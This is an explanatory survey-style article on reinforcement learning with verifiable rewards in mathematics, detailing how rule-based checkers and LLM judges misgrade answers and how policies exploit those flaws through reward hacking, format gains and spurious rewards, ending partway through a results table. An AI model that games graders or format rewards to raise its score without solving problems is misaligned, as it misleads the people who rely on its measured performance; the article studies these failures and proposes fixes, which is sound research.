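# How language models exploit rule-based checkers and LLM judges in mathematical reasoning training, and how the rewards can be made harder to exploit

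## How a mathematical answer is turned into a reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a machine can check. The model in training, which researchers call the policy, writes several solutions to a problem. An automatic grader marks each one right or wrong, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that solutions like the accepted ones become more likely. The method needs only one stored answer per problem, so nobody has to write out worked solutions or rate the attempts by hand. Mathematics suits it because exams and competitions have produced many problems with short, definite answers.

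The grader (many papers say "verifier") may be a program or another language model, and both make mistakes. The learning algorithm's only information about whether a solution is correct is the grader's verdict, so it treats a wrong solution that passes as correct. Occasional random errors do limited damage, but errors that a particular way of writing reliably triggers are more serious, because training makes the model being trained write more of whatever was rewarded.

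The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI's account of how it trained a family of open models. Reinforcement learning for language models commonly used a reward model, a second network trained to predict which responses people prefer. The Tulu team kept the rest of that procedure but replaced the reward model with a function that gives 10 points for a correct response and 0 otherwise. They described this as a simplified form of earlier methods and credited previous work with doing the same for mathematics alone. Half of their roughly 30,000 training prompts were mathematical. The gains were modest. The 8-billion-parameter model improved from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5% on GSM8K.

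Much larger gains came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). One of its models, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, went from general pretraining to reinforcement learning with no worked examples in between. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, reports that most open reasoning models were based on this approach by October 2026.

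### One problem, eight solutions

A training problem might ask how many subsets a set of 19 elements has. Each element is either in a subset or out of it, so the answer is 2^19 = 524,288, and the training data list "524288" as the reference answer. The policy samples eight solutions, which differ because sampling is random. Suppose two are correct, one ending in 524288 and the other in 2^19. Of the six wrong ones, one ends in 524287 because it omits the empty set, and the other five are further off.

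The simplest grader is a rule-based checker, a program that extracts the final answer from each solution and compares it with the reference by fixed rules. Even extracting the answer can be difficult. For GSM8K, the Tulu team took the last number in the response. For MATH, they tried three patterns because models often didn't use the format specified in the prompt. This more lenient extraction could by itself raise a measured score by up to 10 points. DeepSeek asked for the final answer in a fixed place, such as a box. It gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else, plus a separate reward for putting the reasoning inside the right tags.

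Eight ones and zeros then go to the learning algorithm. DeepSeek's is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the company had introduced a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older algorithm, PPO, which the Tulu team used, needs an extra network to estimate how much reward to expect, and that network is usually about as large as the policy. GRPO does without it and compares each solution with the others for the same problem. If the rewards are r₁ to r_G for a group of G solutions, solution i receives the advantage

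$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ is the average of the group's rewards and σ is their standard deviation. With outcome rewards of this kind, every token in the solution gets the same advantage. A positive value makes those tokens more likely next time and a negative value makes them less likely. Two further terms keep the policy from moving too far: one caps the size of a single update, and the other penalises distance from a reference copy of the model.

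With a perfect grader, the rewards in the example are two ones and six zeros. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433 (dividing by eight), so each correct solution receives (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one receives (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Small grading errors change these numbers a lot.

| What the grader does | Accepted | Advantage of accepted solutions | Advantage of rejected solutions |
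|---|---|---|---|
| Grades all eight correctly | 2 of 8 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Also accepts 524287 | 3 of 8 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Rejects 2^19 | 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Accepts everything | 8 of 8 | 0 | none rejected |

If the grader also accepts 524287, that solution receives an advantage of +1.29, the same as the two correct ones, whose advantage has shrunk. Training then reinforces leaving out the empty set as strongly as counting it. An audit cited by Gupta and Joshi found a real checker with this flaw, which passes answers off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or larger.

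If the grader compares the answers character by character, it rejects 2^19, and that correct solution receives −0.38, the same as the wrong ones. Because the penalty applies to every token, it discourages the sound argument as well as the notation. The other correct solution receives +2.65, so the policy still learns something correct from the problem, but from one example instead of two.

When the grader accepts all eight answers or rejects all eight, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem. Such groups are common even with a correct grader, because many problems are too easy or too hard for the policy at a given point in training. DAPO, a later variant of the algorithm, filters them out.

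When rewards are 0 or 1 and the grader accepts a share p of the group, accepted solutions receive an advantage of √((1−p)/p) and rejected ones −√(p/(1−p)). The fewer solutions the grader accepts, the larger the advantage each accepted one receives. Accepting a wrong answer is therefore most harmful on a problem the policy never solves. If all eight solutions in a group are wrong and the grader accepts one, that solution receives +2.65 and is the only one reinforced. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division by the standard deviation. This reduces the extra weight on rare acceptances, but the accepted mistake still has a positive advantage.

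### Naming the errors

The false-positive rate is the share of wrong responses that the grader accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct responses that it rejects. Subtracting both rates from one gives J, which is the share of the true signal that remains when the errors are random. Many papers instead use precision, the share of accepted responses that are correct, and recall, the share of correct responses that the grader accepts. In the subset example, the checker that accepts 524287 has a precision of two thirds and a recall of 1, while the checker that rejects 2^19 has a precision of 1 and a recall of one half.

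Rule-based checkers reject correct answers more often than they accept wrong ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular checkers on mathematical answers and found precision above 99% but an average recall of 86%, which means they rejected about 14% of correct answers.

Precision, the share of accepted responses that are correct, depends on the policy as well as the grader. Suppose a grader accepts every correct response and 2% of wrong ones. If the policy solves half of its problems, about 98% of the accepted responses are correct. On problems that the policy solves once in a hundred attempts, only about a third of the accepted responses are correct.

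All of these measures depend on what counts as "correct", which in this kind of training nearly always means that the final answer matches the reference answer. A solution that reaches the correct answer by a faulty argument therefore earns full reward. Gupta and Joshi point out that the designer chooses this definition, and that if the aim is valid reasoning, such a solution is a false positive.

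Reward hacking occurs when the policy's reward rises because of grader errors while its real performance does not. To detect it, researchers need a second score from a more trusted grader, called the oracle reward, which they record during training but do not train on. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as this grader. Its verdicts on 1,000 examples agreed closely with human ones (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). It is therefore a better grader than most, but it can still make mistakes.

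*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) splits accepted responses into correct ones and hacked ones. Suppose a grader accepts 40 of 100 responses early in training, 38 of them correct, and later accepts 70 of 100, 10 of them correct. The average reward rises from 0.40 to 0.70, which looks like progress. But the share of all responses that are both accepted and correct falls from 0.38 to 0.10, and the hacked share of accepted responses rises from 5% to 86%.

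### Why DeepSeek-R1 relied on rules

GRPO originally used a trained reward model rather than rule-based rewards. In *DeepSeekMath*, this model learned from rule-generated labels and scored 64 solutions per question. The researchers cautioned that a reward signal cannot always be reliable, and that even PRM800K, a data set labelled step by step by trained annotators, contained about 20% wrong labels. They also expected an old reward model to become inadequate as the policy changed, so they experimented with retraining it during the run.

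A year later DeepSeek dropped neural reward models for reasoning tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons. Its researchers had observed that such models are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training, whether they score the final outcome or the individual steps (those that score steps are called process reward models). Retraining them would also take a great deal of computation and complicate training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 solutions per question, or about 5.3 million graded solutions. A weakness that shows up once in 100,000 responses would appear dozens of times in such a run, and GRPO would reinforce it each time.

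DeepSeek had made a similar case a month earlier in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), favoring rules wherever they apply because they resist manipulation. However, the hacking documented in *DeepSeek-R1* occurred with a reward model for helpfulness, not in mathematics. That reward model was trained on preferences between responses, and the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, fell. DeepSeek limited preference rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage of training. The episode is good evidence against using a preference model as a grader for long, but weaker evidence about a language model that is given the correct answer, because a preference model has no reference answer to compare a response with.

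DeepSeek did use a language model as a grader when it collected solutions for a later round of fine-tuning. The team gave DeepSeek-V3 the reference answer and asked it to judge some of the responses that rules could not handle. A grading error at this stage lets a bad example into a fixed data set, but it does not reward the policy for exploiting the grader over thousands of updates.

Relying on rules also restricted which problems the model could train on. The answer to each of the 26,000 mathematics questions in DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning was a number, an expression or an equation. The team left out proofs because it is difficult to determine whether a proof is correct.

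### Why others turned to language models as judges

An LLM judge is a language model that receives a response, usually along with the question and the reference answer, and decides whether the response is correct. Its main advantage is that it can recognise equivalent answers written in different forms. Huang and colleagues give the example of "3 hours" and "180 minutes", and of 0.5π and 90° in a geometry problem. A programmer can write a rule for each such case, but there will always be more cases that the rules don't cover.

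In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that only 60.3% of mathematical questions from real exams had a single-term numerical answer that rules could verify. The figure was 45.4% for questions across many college subjects, including medicine, law and economics. The reference answers in their mathematics test set, which came from Chinese school material, averaged 34 to 54 words depending on the school level, compared with one word in GSM8K.

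Su and colleagues trained policies using the verdicts of language models as rewards. The policy reached 62.7% on the mathematics data with a 72-billion-parameter judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and 58.8% with a 7-billion-parameter judge. The 72-billion-parameter model also graded the test, so if the first policy had learned to exploit a weakness in its judge, the grader would have marked the resulting wrong answers correct too. Su and colleagues compared this grader with GPT-4o and found close agreement (kappa above 0.86 for mathematics), which makes a large distortion less likely but does not rule it out.

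The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes two kinds of reward used in the model's general training stage. Rule-based rewards, according to the report, prevent reward hacking, while a judge that scores responses against a reference answer is meant to avoid the false negatives that rules produce. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same combination for a later model that also handles images.

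A generative judge writes out an analysis before giving its verdict, whereas a discriminative judge outputs only the verdict. (Su and colleagues use the term differently, calling their judge generative although it outputs only a 0 or a 1.) ByteDance built one of each for *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025). The discriminative judge, which answered yes or no, sometimes accepted equivalent answers such as 2^19 and 524288 and sometimes rejected them. On 456 human-labelled cases, it was right 82.7% of the time and the generative judge 99.3%. ByteDance had picked those cases because the discriminative judge handled them inconsistently, so the gap is a poor guide to performance on ordinary responses. On the training examples, the discriminative judge scored above 98% and the generative judge above 99%.

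ByteDance argued that a grader that reasons in detail is harder to hack. Huang and colleagues found the reverse when they attacked graders with meaningless text. Generative graders were easy to fool, notably more so than discriminative ones.

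## Rule-based checkers that reject correct answers

Rule-based checkers usually err by rejecting correct answers, which can happen at any of several steps. They rarely accept meaningless text.

### How a correct answer fails

The checker first has to find the final answer, and it can misread that answer even when the policy has marked it with LaTeX's boxed command. He, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared five checkers in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* and found that one written for the Qwen2.5 models could lose the exponent from a boxed a². Looser extraction can also accept wrong answers. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) deliberately built a checker that takes the first number anywhere in the response, and it accepted 100 of 120 wrong responses. Requiring a marked final answer reduced that to 28.

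Normalisation then removes differences that have no mathematical meaning, such as extra spaces or different LaTeX commands for the same fraction. The programmer has to anticipate each difference. If no rule removes a trailing full stop, for example, "1/2." does not match "1/2".

Next, the checker compares the two strings character by character. This is fast, but it rejects 0.5 when the reference is 1/2. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) sorted the correct answers that one checker rejected into 31 kinds. Many of these fail at this step, such as 1000 for a reference of 10³, or the same solutions listed in a different order.

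A numeric comparison converts both answers to decimals, so 0.5 and 1/2 match. It needs a tolerance, because 600/7 is 85.714285… and a model may write 85.71. A strict tolerance rejects 85.71, while a loose one accepts wrong answers that are close to the correct value.

Checkers compare formulas using a computer algebra library, usually SymPy. It can confirm that (1 − p²)/3 equals (−p² + 1)/3, but only if it can parse both expressions. Huang and colleagues give a problem about the diagonals of a polygon whose reference answer is C_n^4, the number of ways to choose 4 of n points. The checker rejected the policy's answer, n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24, even though it is the same quantity.

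To match some answers to the reference, a grader has to interpret the wording or the question, as with "3 hours" and "180 minutes". One problem from Xu and colleagues asks whether a slow clock or a stopped one is right more often. The policy correctly answered "stopped", but the reference is a full sentence about the stopped clock.

### Rewrites that prove an error

Testing a checker on real responses normally requires a person or another model to decide which responses are correct. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) avoids this by rewriting reference answers. Some rewrites, such as adding a space at the end, cannot change an answer's meaning, so a checker that rejects the result has provably made an error. Others, such as adding one to a number, do change the meaning, so any acceptance is a provable false positive. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing, and researchers had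 mostly applied it to models rather than to the programs that grade them.

In a September 2026 audit, Xin, an independent researcher, applied 43 rewrites to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checker configurations. Of the answers, 2,990 came from existing data sets such as GSM8K and MATH, and 2,000 were synthetic, to cover rarer forms such as sets and intervals. Two of the configurations were settings of Math-Verify, an open-source checker from the company Hugging Face. The default setting looks for LaTeX, and the other looks for plain expressions. The third configuration was a string normaliser descended from DeepSeekMath's code, and the fourth was a cascade that tries an exact match, then a numeric comparison, then SymPy.

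Xin counted a rejection as an error only if the configuration was meant to handle that kind of rewrite. On this basis, acceptance ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. The last column of the table instead covers all 31,266 meaning-preserving rewrites.

| Configuration | Accepted, within intended scope | Returned a verdict | Accepted, all rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 95.2% | 100% | 87% |
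| Cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX (default) | 79.9% | 100% | 80% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% | 42% |

The string normaliser loses its lead in the last column because it rejected every rewritten set and every unreduced fraction, such as 12/36 for 1/3. That column is more relevant to training, where a correct answer that the checker rejects earns no reward, even if the checker was never meant to handle that form of answer.

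The cascade was right about every rewrite it judged. It failed only on inputs it could not parse, for which it returned no verdict. The string normaliser always returned a verdict, but sometimes a wrong one. An engineer would fix the cascade by improving its parser and the normaliser by adding rules. Xin also warns that counting crashes as rejections makes a checker look better than it is, because a program that crashes on every wrong answer would appear to have a false-positive rate of zero. The distinction may make no difference to the policy, because if the training code gives no reward for either a rejection or a missing verdict, these two checkers reward almost the same share of correct answers.

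Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of failures in Math-Verify's default setting and 74.1% in its plain-expression setting. Hugging Face had earlier reported that one evaluation program accepted only about 94% of reference answers when it compared each one with itself, and had blamed the difficulty of parsing LaTeX. Xin concludes that the real problem is careless string handling, which is easy to fix.

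That conclusion depends heavily on the mix of rewrites. About half of them (15,704) changed only whitespace or punctuation. The default setting rejected 37.2% of these and 37.5% of the rewritten sets, but the sets make up only 3.8% of its failures because there were just 634 of them. Real policies produce these variants in other proportions, as Xin acknowledges. Removing a trailing full stop is still worth doing, since it takes almost no effort.

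The two settings of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. This makes papers harder to compare, because two research groups can both report using Math-Verify and still have graded by very different standards.

### Why 10,001 passes for 10,000

The audit also found a false positive with an exact cause. The cascade's numeric step accepts an answer a for a reference r whenever

$$\frac{|a - r|}{|r|} \le 0.0001$$

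If the reference is 10,000 and the answer is 10,001, the left side is 1/10,000, exactly the limit, so the answer passes. If the reference is 9,999 and the answer is 10,000, the left side is 1/9,999, slightly over the limit, so the answer fails. As expected, the cascade accepted all 206 off-by-one answers with references of 10,000 or more and rejected all those with smaller references. The other three configurations rejected every off-by-one answer.

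The margin grows with the size of the reference answer. For the subset problem, whose reference answer is 524,288, the margin is 52.4, so the cascade accepts 104 wrong whole numbers, 52 on each side, including 524,287. Counting problems often have large whole-number answers, and off-by-one errors are typical in them. The cascade accepted 16.0% of off-by-one answers overall (206 of 1,287), but this rate is a poor guide to the risk on any particular problem, because the cascade accepts either all off-by-one answers to that problem or none.

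A checker can avoid this error by requiring exact equality when the reference is a whole number and keeping the tolerance for decimals. Xin did not train any models, so the audit does not show that a policy would learn to miscount. Xin also describes the cascade as a reference design, so it is unclear how many training runs have used this tolerance.

### How often checkers reject real answers

Huang and colleagues measured the errors on answers written by models. They took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematical training sets, sampled two responses per problem from several models, and had GPT-4o label the 8,000 responses. They then ran three checkers on the responses from one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Precision was about 99% or higher for all three, but recall varied.

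| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 86% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 92% | 58% |
| Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 93% | 47% |

The average recall of 86% is for the simplest of the three checkers, which comes with the training framework Verl and mainly matches strings. It therefore rejects 14% of correct answers on average, while the other two, which parse LaTeX, reject 7% or 8%. Among the mathematical sets, all three do worst on Skywork-OR1, the hardest. They do much worse still on a separate set of questions from fields such as physics and finance.

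Recall also falls as the policy gets stronger. Math-Verify accepted about 92% of the correct answers from two models that reason at length, and a larger share from two weaker ones. Huang and colleagues explain that stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers are more complicated to compare. If so, part of the decline comes from the problems rather than from the way stronger models write. All four models date from 2024 and early 2025, so recall may well be lower for current policies.

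Xu and colleagues sampled four responses to each of about 250,000 problems in the Big-Math collection and kept the 226,000 boxed answers that a checker called Prime Verifier marked wrong. Two language models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Grok-3-mini, regraded them. Both models judged 87,000 (38.5%) correct, and a manual check of 200 of those judgments found one error. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was natural language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and notation.

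This 38.5% is the share of rejected answers that were correct, which is different from the false-negative rate, the share of correct answers that were rejected. With about a million responses, 87,000 wrongful rejections imply a false-negative rate of roughly 10% or somewhat more. That agrees with Huang and colleagues' results and with the 10.4% that Gupta and Joshi cite for a rule-based checker on a subset of MATH.

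The gap widens when the answers are equations, matrices or piecewise functions. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, call Math-Verify "surprisingly fragile" on such answers. They collected 168 cases in which Math-Verify disagreed with o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and o3 matched human judgments in 94% of them. This figure does not show how often the two disagree.

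Huang and colleagues' 99% precision applies to ordinary responses from a policy that had never trained against the checker. Math-Verify accepted ten of 60 wrong responses that Ray constructed as tests. All ten contained the reference value but never marked it as the final answer. Ray's rules count that as wrong, though a more lenient examiner might not. A stricter checker based on SymPy accepted none of the 60 and all 40 correct responses, but it could read only 76 of the 100 responses, compared with 90 for Math-Verify.

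### Two repairs

The cheaper repair is to combine existing rules in a better order. He and colleagues dropped the Qwen2.5 checker because it lost information and Prime Verifier because it sometimes stalled. Of the rest, Math-Verify made the fewest errors in both directions. Their reward function for the Skywork-OR1 models works as follows:

1. It extracts the answer that appears after the reasoning.
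2. Math-Verify's parser turns this answer into a standard string.
3. If the string is identical to the reference, the answer passes.
4. If not, Math-Verify compares the two mathematically, after the program has put the reference in a LaTeX box as well.

The string match protects simple answers from errors in the mathematical comparison. He et al. say that putting the reference answer in a box is crucial, because parsing it without one can change the expression. They report no error rate for the finished checker and note that it may still fail on unusual formatting and on problems with several answers.

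The other repair adds a language model but uses it only when the rule-based checker rejects an answer. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned TinyV, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 159,000 examples, half with correct answers and half with wrong ones. TinyV takes the question, the reference answer and the policy's final answer, and outputs "True" or "False". A version that reasons before giving its verdict did about equally well but took 53.7 hours of training time instead of 18.7.

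Adding TinyV to Prime Verifier slowed training by about 6%. Average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 51.8% to 54.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.2% to 60.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Most of the gain comes from one benchmark, HardVerify-Math, whose 250 problems Xu and colleagues selected because Prime Verifier misjudges answers to them. Accuracy on that benchmark rose from 58.6% to 68.7% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 62.7% to 69.1% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On the other three benchmarks, the average gain was 0.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.6 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The 1.6 points come from four more correct answers on a test of 83 questions.

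These benchmarks may understate the improvement, since Prime Verifier graded three of them and rejects correct answers that it fails to recognise. However, Xu and colleagues trained on 5,000 problems that they knew caused false negatives, so the improvement would probably be smaller with an ordinary training set.

The TinyV paper does not report how often TinyV itself accepts wrong answers. TinyV can only turn a rejection into an acceptance, so it cannot remove false positives, and it adds one each time it wrongly outputs "True". About 139,000 of the 226,000 rejected answers in the audit were not confirmed as correct. If TinyV wrongly accepted 5% of those, it would reward about 7,000 mistakes while recovering up to 87,000 correct answers. That would be a net benefit on a fixed set of answers, but it could become a net harm if the policy learned what makes TinyV output "True", as happened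 with another small fine-tuned model that Huang and colleagues used in the same role.

Some of the answers TinyV accepts are also debatable. Xu and colleagues list 1.3% as equivalent to a reference answer of 1.27%, though many examiners would mark 1.3% wrong.

### What the rejections cost in training

Rejecting every correct answer in a group does more harm than rejecting one, like 2^19 in the subset problem, because GRPO then has nothing to learn from. If a checker rejected 14% of correct answers independently, it would reject both correct solutions in a group with two only about 2% of the time. In practice the errors cluster, since the checker compares all solutions to a problem with the same reference answer. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 among the errors in groups of eight, though they note that shared difficulty may explain part of it.

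Xu and colleagues measured the effect while training their two policies with Prime Verifier. Early in training, the checker rejected every solution to 50% of the problems, while the language models that regraded the solutions rejected every solution to only 35%. So on about 15% of the problems, the policy received no reward even though it had produced at least one correct solution. These were hard problems on which correct solutions were rare, so the policy had the most to learn from them. The gap narrowed later in training.

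They also offer a proof that false negatives slow learning, arguing that one update moves the policy further under perfect rewards than under rewards with false negatives. The proof is weaker support than the measurements because it relies on an unstated assumption that the gap between the two success rates stays the same from one step to the next, and because it treats a larger move as a better one. By that standard, a checker that also accepted wrong answers could appear to speed up learning.

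False negatives also affect the choice of training problems. Before training, He and colleagues discarded every problem that the model failed in all 16 attempts, which removed 21.4% of the mathematics problems for their 7-billion-parameter model and 20.7% for the 32-billion-parameter one. This filter also removes solvable problems if the checker rejects every correct answer. The larger model solved far more problems on all 16 attempts but failed almost as many on all 16, which suggests that the checker rejected some correct answers, though wrong reference answers could produce the same pattern.

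Researchers can avoid false negatives by training only on problems with simple answers, but this seems to lower accuracy more than the false negatives do. Xu and colleagues trained the same policies on 5,000 such problems from DeepScaleR, with Prime Verifier as the grader. On HardVerify-Math, Qwen2.5-7B reached 53.0%, compared with 58.6% after training on the harder-to-check problems with the same flawed checker. The two sets differ in other ways, so the form of the answers may not explain the whole difference.

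The measured loss is a few points of accuracy and some wasted computation. Huang and colleagues found a similar gap of 2.3 points when they added an untrained language model behind Math-Verify. A correction to the gradient could compensate for part of the loss if the rejections were random, but most of them depend on how the policy writes its answer. The policy can therefore recover the lost reward by adopting the notation the checker accepts, which raises its score without improving its mathematics.

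## Training gains that come from answer format

In the subset problem, a change of format alone can raise the measured score. Suppose the checker reads only boxed answers, and four of the eight solutions reach the correct answer, 524288, but only one boxes it. The checker accepts only that one, so GRPO penalises the other three correct solutions as heavily as the wrong ones. Over many problems, only boxed answers ever earn the reward, so the policy learns to add the box. Once it boxes every answer, the checker accepts all four correct solutions, and measured accuracy on this problem rises from 12.5% to 50%, although the policy solved it half the time from the start.

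Learning the expected answer format is useful because a program has to find the answer to check it. But it is a mistake to attribute the whole increase in score to better reasoning.

### What a format bonus pays for

Some developers reward format directly. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a reward for using tags that separate the reasoning from the answer, which makes the reasoning easier to study. This reward had the same weight as the reward for a correct answer. If each is worth 1, a wrong answer with tags earns as much as a correct answer without them. The table shows the effect of other format bonuses when a correct answer is worth 1.

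| Response | Bonus of 2 | Bonus of 1 | Bonus of 0.5 | Bonus of 0.5, only if correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, right format | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Correct, wrong format | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, right format | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wrong, wrong format | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under GRPO, the format bonus matters only while some responses in a group have the right format and others don't. Once every response has the tags, the bonus raises all the rewards equally, and subtracting the group average removes it. Equal weights therefore do little harm if the policy learns to use the tags early.

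A larger format bonus can make a well-formatted wrong answer score higher than a badly formatted right one. Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on GSM8K with three fixed rewards in every run, two of them for tags. A response earns 3.0 for correctly paired reasoning and solution tags, plus 0.5 for each of the four tags that appears exactly once, and loses 1.0 for each that is missing or duplicated. The third reward gives 3.0 for an exactly correct answer and 0.9 for one within 10% of the reference, and subtracts 1.5 for a clearly wrong one.

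A clearly wrong answer with perfect tags therefore scores 3.0 + 2.0 − 1.5 = 3.5, while a correct answer with solution tags but no reasoning tags scores 1.0 − 2.0 + 3.0 = 2.0. In a group with two such correct solutions and six perfectly tagged wrong ones, the correct solutions receive an advantage of −1.73 and the wrong ones +0.58. Perfect grading would give the correct solutions +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58.

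*Structure Over Scale* (Kazakov and Javat, 2026) caps the format bonus explicitly to prevent reward hacking. A correct answer earns 1.0, and format adds at most 0.75. But the scheme also has penalties, including 0.3 for missing or unclosed tags. Under these weights, a correct boxed answer whose reasoning tag never closes gets no bonus and loses 0.3, so it scores at most 0.70, while a wrong answer in perfect format scores 0.75. A correct answer is guaranteed to outscore a wrong one only if the gap between the highest and lowest format scores, penalties included, is smaller than the reward for correctness.

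Even a tiny format bonus can have a large effect on problems that the policy never solves. If all eight solutions are wrong and only one has the tags, dividing by the standard deviation gives that one an advantage of +2.65, whether the bonus is 0.75 or 0.01. Kazakov and Javat left out the division, so a small bonus has a small effect in their runs. Giving the bonus only to correct answers removes the problem, because every wrong answer then gets zero reward. But a policy that rarely solves anything then gets almost no training in the format either.

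Format rewards can also slightly reduce accuracy. DeepSeek later added a reward for the share of the reasoning written in the target language, because the model had been mixing languages. The reward made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance.

### The same answer in a new box

An answer format learned on mathematics problems can inflate a model's scores on other tests. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured this in pairs of released models, each made up of a base model and a model that another group had trained from it by RLVR alone. Lyu scored every model's outputs twice, once with an answer extractor copied from public code and once with a fixed extractor written to treat both models alike.

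The fixed extractor accepts a letter in a box, alone on a line, or after a cue such as "the answer is" or "option". If it finds no such letter, it marks the answer wrong, whichever model produced it. It found an answer in 87% of the base models' outputs and 88% of the trained models'. Lyu calls the part of the gain that disappears under this extractor the "format gain".

The main result covers four pairs of base and trained models with about 7 billion parameters. Two pairs start from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one from Qwen2.5-7B and one from Mistral-7B, and all the trained models come from the SimpleRL project. Lyu tested them on three multiple-choice benchmarks outside the mathematics they had trained on. These were MMLU (many academic subjects), its harder version MMLU-Pro, and ARC-Challenge (school science questions). Across 46 comparisons with a clear gain, the average improvement was 22.5 points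 with the public extractors but 4.0 points with the fixed extractor on the same outputs, so 82% of the reported gain was format gain (95% interval 77% to 87%).

The trained models boxed their answers more often than the base models did. Among outputs with a readable answer, the share containing a box rose from 26.6% in the base models to 58.3% in the trained ones, including two more pairs of models that showed no usable gain. Most of the base models' unboxed answers appeared in ordinary sentences. Cut-off responses do not explain the difference, because the share rose even more, from 34.7% to 81.9%, on questions where neither model reached the length limit.

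Outputs from Qwen2.5-7B and the model trained from it show how much scores depend on the answer extractor. Each model answered 500 ARC-Challenge questions under a prompt that asked for a boxed letter.

| Extractor | Where it finds the answer | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| MATH evaluation code | Last box only | +30.6 points |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | Box or explicit statement | +9.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math's evaluation code | Box first, then letters in the text | +1.0 point |
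| OpenAI's simple-evals | A line reading "Answer: X" | −1.8 points |

Even the 9.8-point gain is too high here. The base model often wrote out the chosen option on its own line, which the fixed extractor misses. When language models graded 80 of these responses from each model, the base and trained models both scored 90%.

Lyu had language models read 2,720 responses without telling them which model wrote each one or what the correct answer was. Their readings matched the fixed extractor's on 98.6% of the responses in which the extractor found a letter. Replacing the extractor's readings with theirs lowers the format share from 82% to 77%, a difference that could be due to chance. No person has checked the responses, so both figures depend on automatic reading, but the language models share no code with the extractor.

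On GSM8K and MATH-500, a 500-problem test drawn from MATH, almost none of the gain came from format. Both the base and the trained models boxed 96% to 97% of their readable answers. The average gain was therefore nearly the same with the box-only extractor (about 9.7 points) and with the fixed one (about 9.6 points). The same training that produced mostly format gains on multiple choice had raised accuracy on mathematics, at least as measured by final answers.

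A format gain can still occur in mathematics if the base model does not yet use the expected format. Lyu cites a 2026 study by Chang and colleagues, who found that most of the gain under a strict scorer in their GRPO runs came from a narrowing gap between its verdicts and those of a lenient scorer. Lyu also cites Xiaomi's developers, who observed that the first reinforcement learning steps mainly adapted their MiMo model to the answer extractor.

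The 82% figure did not hold for a larger model that Lyu tested, Qwen2.5-32B trained with DAPO. Only 2.1% of its reported gain was format gain. The base model already boxed 99.2% of its answers when instructed to, and the trained model rarely boxed them without the instruction. Lyu had declared in advance that a share below 40% for this pair of base and trained models would limit the result to models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. The pair also differs in training method and developer, so size may not be the reason.

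The 82% doesn't apply to published scores either, because Lyu generated new outputs with new prompts, and most of the reported gain comes from extractors that read the box first. The format share was 56% with Qwen2.5-Math's extractor, which also reads letters in the text. The SimpleRL developers based their evaluation on that extractor's code. Still, 13 of the 17 out-of-domain multiple-choice results that Lyu found in 18 model releases were scored by extracting answers from generated text, so the same problem could affect them.

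### Score gains from random rewards

Rescoring cannot detect a gain in which the policy's answers change but the policy learns no mathematics from the reward. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, produced such gains by replacing the correct-answer reward with deliberately bad ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which initially scored 49.4% on MATH-500, with GRPO for 300 steps.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 | Gain on AIME 2024 |
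|---|---|---|
| Matching the correct answer | +29.1 points | +15.3 points |
| Matching a wrong answer | +24.1 points | +10.2 points |
| A coin flip | +21.4 points | +10.2 points |
| Any non-empty box | +13.8 points | +10.3 points |

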